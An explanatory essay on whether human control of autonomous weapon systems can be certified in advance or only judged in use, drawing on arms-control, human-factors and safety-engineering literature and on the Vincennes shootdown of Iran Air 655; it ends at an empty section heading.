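# Can human control of a weapon system be certified, or only judged in its context of use?

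## What would a certificate of human control certify?

Human control of a weapon system is people's ability to make informed choices in time to bring about or prevent what the weapon does. It matters most for weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Some of these are old and widespread. According to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), at least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision once a crew has switched them on. Governments have discussed newer and more mobile weapons of this type at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. Ingvild Bode, writing for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), calls a sufficient level of human control over the use of force a recognised principle of governance. If states hold to that principle, somebody has to check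 that a given weapon meets it. Armed forces usually check equipment by testing it before they field it.

A hypothetical air-defence battery goes through its trials on a range, with an experienced crew under orders to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles. When the testers inject a false track, the crew notices and cancels the engagement in time. The army accepts the battery and later sends it to a coast beneath a busy air route. The new crew has trained mostly on a simulator, and its orders allow automatic fire at any fast-approaching aircraft that does not identify itself. The hardware and software are the same. According to Horowitz and Scharre, people control such systems by setting the rules of engagement, by deciding when to activate the system, and by watching it and turning it off when the situation no longer suits it. On the coast, the rules have changed and so have the people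 who activate and watch the battery, so the trials do not establish whether it is still under human control.

### How armed forces approve and direct a weapon

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body, made before use, that something meets a stated standard under stated conditions. In civil aviation, for example, a regulator issues a type certificate for a new airliner once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the airworthiness rules. That certificate covers the design of the aircraft, and pilots are licensed separately.

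Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Suppose the battery's specification requires an abort command to reach an interceptor in flight within half a second. Engineers can verify that with timing instruments. To validate the abort function, they would have to seat a crew at the console and find out whether the crew spots a wrongly identified aircraft early enough to use the command. A system may pass verification and fail validation, for instance because a warning appears on a screen that nobody looks at during an engagement. Operational testing extends validation by having service personnel use the equipment in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, calls for tests in realistic environments against adversaries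 who adapt.

Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how to fight and use its equipment. *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of UK policy by the campaign group Article 36, quotes a 2011 British doctrine note in which an unmanned aircraft searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The note calls it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and states that this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly and satisfied the rules of engagement.

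Rules of engagement are orders stating when and how forces may use their weapons. The UK government told parliament in 2012 that pilots of the Reaper, a remotely piloted armed drone, release weapons under the same rules as the crews of manned combat aircraft. The government keeps those rules confidential, as Article 36 points out, so an outside examiner could not read one of the documents that control of the aircraft depends on.

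Certification is a small part of what keeps a weapon under control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper by Boardman and McNeish from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists ten supports for human control throughout a military AI system's life. Testing and certification together are one of the ten. Another includes doctrine and rules of engagement, and a third is training personnel.

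### Three accounts of human control

An examiner would also need a standard, but none has been agreed. The group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate, and its 2013 paper set out three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why any object has been identified as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

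Positive action is the easiest of these requirements to examine, because engineers can test on a bench whether the weapon can fire without a human act. To assess whether information is adequate, an examiner would have to look beyond the weapon to the intelligence feeds, the planning staff and the place of the attack. Accountability depends on military law and the chain of command, so inspecting the hardware would not establish it.

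Article 36 ties all three to individual attacks. It accepts that one attack may include several target objects. But it holds that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought, and that setting the parameters of a mission is not enough. Switching the coastal battery to automatic might count as the positive action that starts an attack, or as setting parameters for many attacks to come, depending on how long the crew leaves it on and what flies into range.

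Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to each requirement. She argues that the law of armed conflict already demands the information, that compulsory human authorisation cancels the speed for which forces want autonomy, and that accountability applies after an attack and has no effect on how the system behaves. The loss of speed is a real disadvantage for a battery with seconds to respond, but it is not a reason to think that control survives without human authorisation. Her point about accountability matters more for certification. If she is right, testing the weapon's behaviour could never show whether one of the standard's three requirements had been met.

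Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, started from weapons already in service. They reasoned that a definition which outlaws uncontroversial weapons will persuade no government. A 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and scholars, had asked for full awareness of the target area and a means to abort the attack. By that measure, they replied, nobody has been in control of a projectile since the first person threw a rock. Their own account has three components:

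- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the forces have trained its operators, so that control over its use is effective.

Design reviews, test reports and training records would serve as evidence for the last of these, so certifying it would be close to ordinary certification. The other two are harder to certify because they describe what operators do and know while they use the weapon. To show what a conscious decision excludes, Horowitz and Scharre borrow the example of a person in a room who presses a button, which fires a weapon, whenever a light goes on. A human fires the weapon each time, but the control is "far from meaningful". An examiner with only the wiring diagram could not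 tell this person from an officer who weighs each alert. The method also has a weakness, because a definition that has to fit current practice assumes that the crews of today's defensive systems have control, which is part of what critics dispute.

The most general account comes from a NATO research group on human factors. As Boardman and McNeish report it, people have control when they are able to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence an AI-based system, so as to enable an effect they want or prevent one they do not want. An earlier NATO team had broken control into six dimensions:

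- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, in real time or by setting bounds in advance;
- time to take in information, decide and act;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its outputs;
- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

This suits an examiner better in one respect, because testers can at least try to measure each dimension, for example by timing a crew or quizzing it on what the system will do next. But a certificate needs a pass mark, and none exists. Boardman and McNeish stress that the dimensions are matters of degree and change during use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out chains of tasks for commanders, identifies supervision as the largest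 gap in current test methods. Criteria for adequate awareness, intervention time and workload still have to come from human-factors research. Until they exist, the paper concludes, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that anyone exercises oversight.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) runs into the same problem when it scores control on five dimensions: how well the deploying state understands the system, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. Override gets the largest weight, 0.30, based on European Union law and Red Cross guidance. The paper found no published study that had elicited relative weights for these dimensions. The choice of weights matters because a missile that nobody can recall after launch would score badly on override, while Horowitz and Scharre count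 such a missile as under control if trained people understand how it will behave.

### Machine, people and occasion

An example from *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) helps to sort these requirements. An expert archer sets up the shot, senses the changing wind and releases during a lull. The shot requires an accurate bow, a competent archer and a lull. A bow-maker could vouch for the bow and an archery teacher for the archer, but nobody could vouch in advance that the wind would drop.

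A 2020 study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar division, grouping control measures by the weapon's design, the environment of use and the user's interaction with the weapon. For the coastal battery, the elements of the three accounts divide roughly as follows.

| Element | Machine | People | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
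| Information about the target | What sensors and displays can show | Skill in reading the display, and in doubting it | How crowded or confusing the sky is |
| Understanding of the weapon | Regular behaviour, a clear display of its mode | Training and experience | How far conditions resemble those of training |
| Time to decide | The delay between alert and firing | Speed and workload of the crew | Speed and number of the incoming objects |
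| Human act to fire or stop | A firing switch, an abort command | Readiness to use them | Orders that allow it, communications that work |
| Conscious decision | A prompt, at most | Attention and judgement | Fatigue, fear, pressure from above |
| Accountability | A record of actions | Commanders who know their duties | Who gave which order that day |

Hardly any element fits in only one column. A firing circuit that cannot close without a human act comes closest. Training is a property of the people. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Masoud Zamani points out that sufficient training is evidence of the operator's competence and implies no particular degree of control over the system.

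The situation in which a weapon is used can change what control requires, even when the machine's function stays the same. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, asked delegates in Geneva to imagine two defensive systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. The panel said that good design and continued supervision could be enough for interception, but that before a counterattack somebody has to understand the situation at the place the fire came from, where there may be civilians, and make a legal judgement.

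### Capacity for control and exercised control

Capacity for control is what a weapon's design allows people to know, decide and stop, whether or not they do so. Exercised control is the control that particular people had over a particular use of the weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the Geneva talks, gives the example of an operator who might be able to control every aspect of a weapon system but only press a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. The paper uses this example to separate control over a weapon from judgement over the use of force, and the United States prefers to speak of judgement. The example also shows that a design can provide full capacity for control while the operator exercises almost none of it.

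The person with the light bulb is worse off, because they have no information to act on and so no capacity to exercise. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes the same type of failure in an autonomous car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. The design gives the driver too little time and awareness to intervene, so the driver is never in control but is likely to be blamed. Boardman and McNeish call the military equivalent nominal human control, where a person is there to satisfy policy or absorb responsibility but has little or no real influence.

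A weapon that lacks the capacity for human control should fail any examination, because nobody could exercise control over it. But having the capacity doesn't guarantee that anyone will exercise control, and an authorised body issues a certificate before the weapon is used. What the body can certify also depends on what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" variously for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over individual attacks. A body could examine a weapon system and its functions in advance, but if the standard concerns individual attacks, as Article 36 insists, it would be certifying events that haven't happened yet.

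A regulator that issues an airliner's type certificate is in effect making a prediction about thousands of future flights with crews it has never met. Whether a weapon could have a comparable certificate depends on how far human control shown with one crew, under one set of orders, carries over to other crews and orders.

Some designers hope to narrow the gap by changing how the system is built. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes to make human authority a property of the system, so that it does not depend on an operator being careful under pressure. Authorised staff could reject any output without disrupting the work, and could trace the model, data and rules behind it. Ambiguous or grave cases would go automatically to a higher level of review, and no output could trigger force directly. An examiner could check all of this before deployment. The automatic referral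 and the bar on direct triggering would compel people to take part but not to think, so the operator in the American example could go on approving by reflex.

States, too, have mostly described human control as a capacity. The Lieber Institute article takes six elements of human control from the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, and five of them are abilities, including the ability to limit targets, to restrict the duration and area of use, and to deactivate the system. Describing the elements as abilities makes them easier to certify. By contrast, *Operationalising human control*, an article in the Australian military journal Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for the user's control at the point of use, including during a specific attack.

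The most popular shorthand in this field does not help to tell the two apart. People speak of a human "in the loop" when the weapon waits for approval, "on the loop" when it acts unless a supervisor stops it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can step in. These labels describe a person's position, but not what the person can see, how much time there is, or whether the person understands the system well enough to disagree with it. Boardman and McNeish warn that the image oversimplifies a more complex set of relationships, and ICRAC, the robot arms control committee, dismisses the labels as "gross terms". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that supervision on the loop turns into rubber-stamping when decision times shrink and operators defer to the machine. Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute opens with an imagined strike in which even the position is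 unclear. A Reaper's operator seems to be in the loop, because the aircraft requests approval to attack a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. But the aircraft fires while the operator is still deliberating, and six noncombatants die.

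## Why is control said to emerge from the crew, the rules and the tempo of battle?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often describe human control as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and no part has it alone. Traffic jams are also emergent, so a mechanic who inspected every car on a motorway would not learn whether a jam was about to form. Critics of certification base an argument on this idea.

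1. Whether people control what a weapon does depends on interactions among the weapon, its crew, doctrine, the rules of engagement, the tempo of events and the enemy.
2. A test fixes some of these and samples others over a limited range.
3. In war, the conditions that the testers fixed or sampled change.
4. Therefore a good test result cannot guarantee that people will have control of the weapon in use.

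Tempo here means how fast decisions are needed compared with how fast people can make them. In the coastal battery's trials, the testers kept the crew and the orders fixed and tested only a small sample of enemy behaviour. All three changed when the battery moved to the coast.

The argument combines ideas from accident research, cognitive psychology, the study of military targeting and a NATO research group. Not all of these sources support the way critics use them.

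### From safety to control

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She writes that nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one of its valves. A valve that opens every time the software commands it can still cause an explosion if the software opens it while the tank downstream is full. The valve is reliable, but its safety depends on the plant around it. The trade magazine *Control* reported that Leveson told an engineering audience that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". The essay *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes a passage in which she traces accidents to inadequate control at each level of the organisations that develop and operate a system.

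Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller must meet. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves. The battery's crew acts through the abort command and observes through the display, and an examiner can inspect both on the machine. The goal comes from the crew's orders. The model is the crew's own idea of what the battery will do next, which depends on training and may be wrong even when every display works. An examiner who looks only at the machine can therefore check two of the four conditions.

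In Leveson's theory, safety is an emergent property and control is the means by which organisations achieve it. Researchers who write about weapons call control itself emergent, which is reasonable because her four conditions for control depend on people, orders and equipment together. The *STPA Handbook*, which she wrote with John Thomas, also covers using her hazard analysis method for emergent properties other than safety.

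But Leveson, an engineer, wants to make emergent properties manageable. Analysts who use her method name the outcomes they want to prevent, work out which commands could lead to them if given wrongly, too late or not at all, and set constraints that rule those cases out. A critic of certification can cite her for the premise that control depends on interactions, but she does not support the idea that emergent properties cannot be assured in advance.

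### Crew and console as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of cognitive systems engineering, reached a similar position from psychology. In a 1983 paper and later in their book *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), they treated a person and a machine as one system and asked how well that system keeps control of events. They rejected the usual view of the two as separate components that exchange signals across an interface.

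They draw the boundary of such a system by a practical rule. Anything that matters for keeping control is part of the system if the system can control it, and part of the environment if it can't. By this rule the battery's operators, their console and their line to headquarters are inside, while the weather, the airliners and the attacker are outside. Certifying only the console is therefore too narrow, but the certification can't extend to the attacker, whom no army can hold to a specification.

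Hollnagel's account of how control degrades helps explain why tempo gets so much attention. He describes four modes of control. In the strategic mode, people plan ahead and weigh competing aims, and in the tactical mode they follow known procedures. With less time they become opportunistic and act on whatever stands out. In the scrambled mode, their next action is close to random. Which mode people are in depends largely on how much time they believe they have. A crew could therefore begin an engagement in the tactical mode and end it in the scrambled mode, even if only the number of tracks on the console has changed. The model does not include time thresholds between modes, so testers would have to measure them for the crew in question.

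Leveson and Hollnagel disagree sharply about what produces safety. Hollnagel holds that things usually go right because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. He calls this view Safety-II and the conventional approach Safety-I. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that his description of the conventional approach bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least seventy years. The dispute matters for certification because an examiner can list and test the designed constraints that keep people in control. But if crews keep control mainly by improvising, the examiner would have to watch them at work, since much of what matters appears in no document. A real battery probably relies on both constraints and improvisation, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

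### Control along the chain of command

The crew also acts only at the end of a long process. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose and attack targets, questioned the common assumption that operators of crewed weapons have meaningful control because they handle the weapons directly, in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's blog. A fighter pilot, for example, may release a guided bomb through cloud, at coordinates that somebody else supplied. By then, intelligence staff have identified the target, specialists have picked the bomb and the fuse, planners have estimated the harm to civilians, and a commander has approved the attack. The pilot can refuse to release the bomb but has little independent evidence on which to refuse.

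In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof argues that abstract concepts are of little use when they ignore the operational context in which armed forces apply them. She concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. Trabucco similarly writes, in her Modern War Institute article about the imagined drone strike, that public attention goes to the operator and misses the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the aircraft to strike in remote areas.

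This widens the first premise, since control now depends on people who may be far from the weapon. It also weakens the pessimism that critics draw from that premise. Intelligence staff and planners often work at desks, hours or days before an attack, and they leave records. An inspector can audit how a headquarters chooses targets much more easily than how a crew thinks during a raid. When more of the control is exercised early in the chain, less of it depends on the tempo of battle.

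Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO bring these strands together in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They describe a chain of 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, and say that there is no single moral decision maker in it. Their approach rests on three principles:

- human control should be a core objective in every phase of analysis, design and evaluation;
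- it affects every part of the system, including the people, the machines, their interactions and the context;
- it extends over time, and several people exercise it, some in advance and some in real time.

An inspector can detect a banned chemical in a shell, but human control of a weapon is hard to detect, they argue, because it is a relation between humans, technology and context. Inspecting the weapon alone would therefore not be enough to establish it.

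The Dutch team also ran a small experiment in which soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, in a team with doglike robots. The soldiers reported that not knowing what a robot was doing while it was out of sight hampered their sense of control. This could happen without the robot becoming any less obedient. The experiment is thin support for the first premise, since it had only eight participants, the robots were unarmed, and a feeling of control is not the same as control. Some of the soldiers added that they did not want control if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. This suggests a risk in adding approvals to increase control, because each one takes up attention that the soldier needs for something else.

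### The NATO group and its blank spaces

NATO's HFM-330 research group treats human control as part of a complex socio-technical system of people, organisations and technology rather than as a simple attribute, according to a summary by Nordic Defence Sector. The group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), came out in January 2026. It classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), whether one person or several exercise it, and whether it is direct or indirect. The group identifies 17 possible methods for ensuring control, including design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and organisational training, and stresses that no universal solution exists.

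This is the closest that human-factors specialists in the alliance have come to officially stating the emergence view. The group still drafted requirements, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. Under the draft requirement on time, a system must give an appropriately trained human "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. The brackets mark a blank that each project must fill with a measurable value and a test. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025), a later paper on van Diggelen's approach, still finds it unclear how to turn human control into verifiable requirements.

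Like the bracket, the phrase "appropriately trained human" creates a difficulty, because it makes the crew part of a requirement that engineers will place on the machine. How much time is sufficient depends on the crew.

### Fifty seconds to decide

Suppose the coastal battery's project office tries to fill in the blank. The numbers below are invented, but any air-defence planner has to do this kind of arithmetic.

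The radar detects an incoming missile 90 seconds before impact. An interceptor must launch at least 30 seconds before impact to reach the missile in time. The system needs 10 seconds to process the detection and display a track. That leaves the crew 90 − 30 − 10 = 50 seconds to decide. To judge a track, an operator has to work out whether it could be an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a false return. If the crew judges tracks one at a time, it can judge only as many as it can finish in 50 seconds.

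In 50 seconds, a practised crew that needs 12 seconds a track can judge four tracks, and a new crew that needs 20 can judge two. Then headquarters, worried about airliners, orders the battery to get confirmation from an outside command post before it judges any track. The call takes 35 seconds. In the remaining 15, the practised crew can judge one track and the new crew cannot finish judging any.

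The enemy can also change how much time the crew has. If the missile flies lower and the radar detects it only 70 seconds before impact, the crew has 30 seconds to decide if it skips the call. If it makes the call, the confirmation arrives five seconds too late to fire.

| Warning before impact | Outside confirmation | Time to decide | Practised crew | New crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | No | 50 seconds | 4 tracks | 2 tracks |
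| 90 seconds | Yes | 15 seconds | 1 track | None |
| 70 seconds | No | 30 seconds | 2 tracks | 1 track |
| 70 seconds | Yes | None | None | None |

The weapon is the same in every row, but the effect of each change depends on the others. This is the interaction described in the first premise. Against a single missile with 90 seconds' warning, the order to call headquarters does not affect whether the practised crew can judge the track, but it makes judgement impossible for the new crew. Against two missiles, the order prevents both crews from making that judgement.

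Headquarters presumably gave the order to strengthen human control by adding a second person's judgement. If the officer at the command post has a better picture of the air traffic than the crew, together they may control the shot better than the crew would alone. If the officer sees the same ambiguous track on a similar screen, the crew has waited 35 seconds for a second opinion based on no new information. The crew can again use all 50 seconds for judgement if the order lets it keep judging tracks while it waits, although it cannot launch an interceptor until the answer comes.

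When nobody has time to judge a track, a default determines whether the battery fires. Holding fire lets a missile through, while firing may hit an airliner. A commander who chose the default in advance could claim, with some justification, to have controlled the result. Boardman and McNeish accept that setting limits beforehand may be the only feasible form of control for point defences, which can have to respond too quickly for real-time supervision. The table counts only real-time judgement, so a zero does not prove that all human control has gone.

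How much control the default preserves depends on how well the commander could foresee the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that people who decide further in advance have more time to deliberate but less accurate information. They also give a series of examples in which the human decision becomes harder to find. A guided torpedo that hits its target carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound is a less clear case, because the people who laid it described the target less precisely. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. They see no sharp boundary in this series and leave the matter to expert judgement. The coastal battery's orders, to fire at any fast-approaching aircraft that does not identify itself, put it nearer to the vessel than to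 the torpedo. An airliner with a broken transponder fits that description, although the commander who wrote the orders did not decide to shoot at an airliner.

### How much the argument proves

The argument's conclusion, that a test result cannot guarantee control in use, is true, but the same holds for any test. A car that passes its brake test may still fail to stop on ice, and nobody concludes that brake tests should be abolished. For the argument to be a particular objection to certifying human control, the changes between test and war must be large enough to remove control from people who had it in the test. The table gives a reason to expect this when time is short. With ten minutes' warning, by contrast, both crews could judge a small raid even after calling headquarters, and the difference between them would hardly matter.

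Where changes of that size are likely, the argument does show that nobody can certify the weapon alone as controlled. A finding about the weapon alone would have to be the same in every row of the table, but against one missile the crew can judge the track in some rows and not in others, so any single finding would be wrong in some rows. An examiner could still find that no crew can control the weapon. If the track appeared on the screen two seconds before the last moment to fire, no crew could judge it, and the examiner could establish that by timing the display, without a crew.

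Even if control is emergent, people may still be able to certify aspects of it, because emergent properties can be predictable. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property "weakly emergent" if somebody who knew the parts and their arrangement could work it out, even if only by simulating the whole. The control in the table is weakly emergent at most, since a subtraction and a division are enough to predict it. An authorised body could approve the battery for use by a crew that judges a track in 12 seconds or less, under orders that leave at least 50 seconds, against up to four missiles at once. People can measure or write down each of those conditions. To conclude that certification is impossible, a critic would also have to claim that an approval may cover only hardware, or that nobody can state and enforce the conditions of use. Emergence implies neither claim, and the second needs separate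 evidence.

The case for scepticism grows with the complexity of the weapon. Boardman and McNeish warn that interactions between several AI systems, their operators and other human-machine teams are likely to produce complex and unanticipated behaviour, and that people may control each system yet lose control of the combination. This could happen with two batteries that share tracks if each crew assumes that the other has checked the track. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the way people and learning machines adapt to each other over time a "wicked problem" for analysis. The table also depends on the weapon staying the same, and retraining a model changes it. Nobody has an equivalent of the subtraction for a network of such weapons, so an examiner would have to predict control from simulations, which may leave out the interaction that causes people to lose it.

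### Aircraft safety is emergent too

The most serious objection to the emergence argument comes from civil aviation. The safety of a flight depends on the aircraft, the pilots, the mechanics, the controllers, the airline's procedures and the weather, so by Leveson's reasoning it is an emergent property. Yet regulators certify airliners, and far fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. The argument therefore cannot show that emergent properties are impossible to certify.

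Part of the explanation is that regulators approve airlines and maintenance as well as licensing pilots. They also build assumptions about people into the rules for the aircraft. American rules for large aircraft require that pilots be able to change from one flight condition to another without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. For larger airliners, the manufacturer must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds, in darkness and using no more than half the exits. The rules for a full demonstration set minimum shares of women and of people over 50 among the passengers.

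Aircraft evacuation is an emergent property, since it depends on doors, aisles, cabin crew and the behaviour of a crowd. Real passengers reach for their luggage, and a real fire fills the cabin with smoke, so an evacuation demonstration does not predict how any particular escape will go. Regulators use it as a fixed standard that a bad cabin layout will fail. An army could similarly test a battery with a standard crew and a standard raid. It would learn something useful about the battery, but not whether the battery's actual crew will be in control on a given night.

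Aviation has also got its assumptions about people wrong. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down command within seconds. In 2018 and 2019 two crews faced that command amid several alarms and lost control of their aircraft, and 346 people died. Regulators grounded the type until Boeing had changed the software, and required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator. The crashes support the premise that control depends on the crew and the situation. The response to them shows that certification is still workable because regulators find out when an assumption fails and have the power to act.

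Several differences affect how far the comparison with aviation applies to weapons, and changing rules of engagement are perhaps the easiest to deal with. These rules change far more in war than an airline's procedures do, but the armed force writes them, so in principle it can refuse to use a weapon under rules it has not tested. The obstacle is that there is no outside body to object if a commander under attack loosens the rules at short notice, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an airline that drops a required procedure. Boardman and McNeish think control must be reassessed rapidly in the field, and they expect this to be hard.

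Rare use is a weak objection by itself. An air-defence crew may train for years and fight for one night, but most airline pilots also experience an engine failure on take-off only in a simulator, and the training appears to serve them well. Rarity matters more when the simulator cannot reproduce what the crew will face, such as a tactic that the enemy has not yet used. Engine failures do not pose this problem because aviation authorities know what they look like.

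The shortage of data is more serious, because aviation depends on data to correct its mistakes. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a false assumption about pilots will sooner or later show up in incident reports or a crash. Many weapons go unused in combat for years, and even a long war may produce few engagements under any one set of orders. Israel's Iron Dome is an exception, having intercepted thousands of rockets since 2011, a substantial record by military standards. But that record comes from Israeli crews following Israeli orders against particular opponents, and another country that bought the system would have different crews, orders and opponents.

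A deeper difference is that an enemy looks for weak points, while the storms an aircraft flies through do not. An attacker who learns that a practised crew can judge four tracks has a reason to send five, and one who learns about the call to headquarters has a reason to jam the line. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that enemies may also exploit a force's own moral standards, for example by hiding weapons in hospitals. Because the enemy helps to choose the conditions, the share of trials in which a crew kept control is a poor estimate of how often it will do so in war. This objection has less force against a finding about limits. If the crew can handle four tracks with 50 seconds to decide, an enemy who sends five has exceeded that limit, not disproved it, though a commander facing five missiles must still decide what to do with the battery.

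Another difference from aviation, which critics of certification seem to mention less often than the enemy, is that people can lose control of a weapon without any visible result. An airliner crash leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. A crew that approves every recommendation by reflex will leave the same firing log as a crew that judges each one, as long as the recommendations are right. The executive summary of a NATO STO symposium on human control in information warfare called for robust metrics of such control, which suggests that specialists did not yet have them. Without a measure, nobody can count failures the way aviation counts accidents.

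## What do accidents with approved weapons show?

Armed forces do not count how often crews lose control of a weapon, but they do investigate when an approved weapon destroys an airliner or one of their own aircraft. Investigators can compare the radar recordings with what the crew said and did. The best-documented inquiries are American and mostly concern air defence, where crews have little time and mistakes leave wreckage. Critics of certification cite these accidents as evidence that human control fails because of the context of use, but an engineer can read the same inquiries as lists of faults that testing should have found.

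### A climbing airliner, reported as diving

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy had accepted the ship's air-defense system, Aegis, for combat. Aegis combines radar, computers, displays and missiles. The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), rated the ship's combat systems, training and personnel readiness as satisfactory. Aegis recorded its own data, so the investigators could compare what the radar measured with what the crew told the captain.

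| Time (GMT) | What the radar recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Began to track it |
| 06:50 | About 40 miles away | Having already sent warnings on the military distress frequency, began them on the international one too; reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Captain told headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
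| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 06:53 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | A petty officer began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet every mile, while the display at his own station would have shown it climbing. The investigators asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. One explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure that a fighter is attacking may reject data that do not fit. The captain's main adviser on air warfare passed the reports on without checking them, although a glance at his console would have shown the climb.

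Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types, which remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis would have passed again if the Navy had repeated its tests of the radar's altitude measurements.

However, the conditions around the machine had changed a lot. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, one of its guns had jammed, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July holiday. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark in 1987, commanders had revised the rules of engagement to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at. Under regional guidance, crews were to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed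 enemy". General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had that guidance corrected after the accident. The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, but Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

The captain had also rearranged his crew for the Gulf. He seated his best air-warfare officer beside him, and an inexperienced officer took over the post normally responsible for checking reports from the consoles. Crist considered the change tactically sound but found that it had in effect removed a double check. No trial of Aegis could have revealed this problem, because it came from a later decision about crew assignments.

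But a system can perform as designed and still be poorly designed. To query an aircraft's identification transponder, an operator had to place an electronic gate over the aircraft's position, and the gate did not follow the aircraft. The operator left it over the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian military also used, so the signal that led the crew to report an F-14 may have come from another aircraft. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Testers could have found both weaknesses by putting an ordinary crew through a busy exercise. These were failures of validation, since the equipment met its specification but did not give the captain what he needed.

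It is unclear whether better displays would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the false altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, given everything else the captain believed. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The captain did exercise some control, though with false information. At 20 miles he rejected a request to fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft.

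The frigate Sides offers a rough comparison, since it tracked the same aircraft from nearby but was not in the gun battle. Its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat.

In the US Department of Defense inquiry, the altitude recordings deserve more trust than Crowe's opinion that Iran bore the principal responsibility and that the captain had no other prudent course. The recordings are hard to dispute, and they embarrassed the Navy. Crowe was a Navy officer, and the Navy had bought Aegis and sent the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the remedies would include modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

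### Drift over northern Iraq

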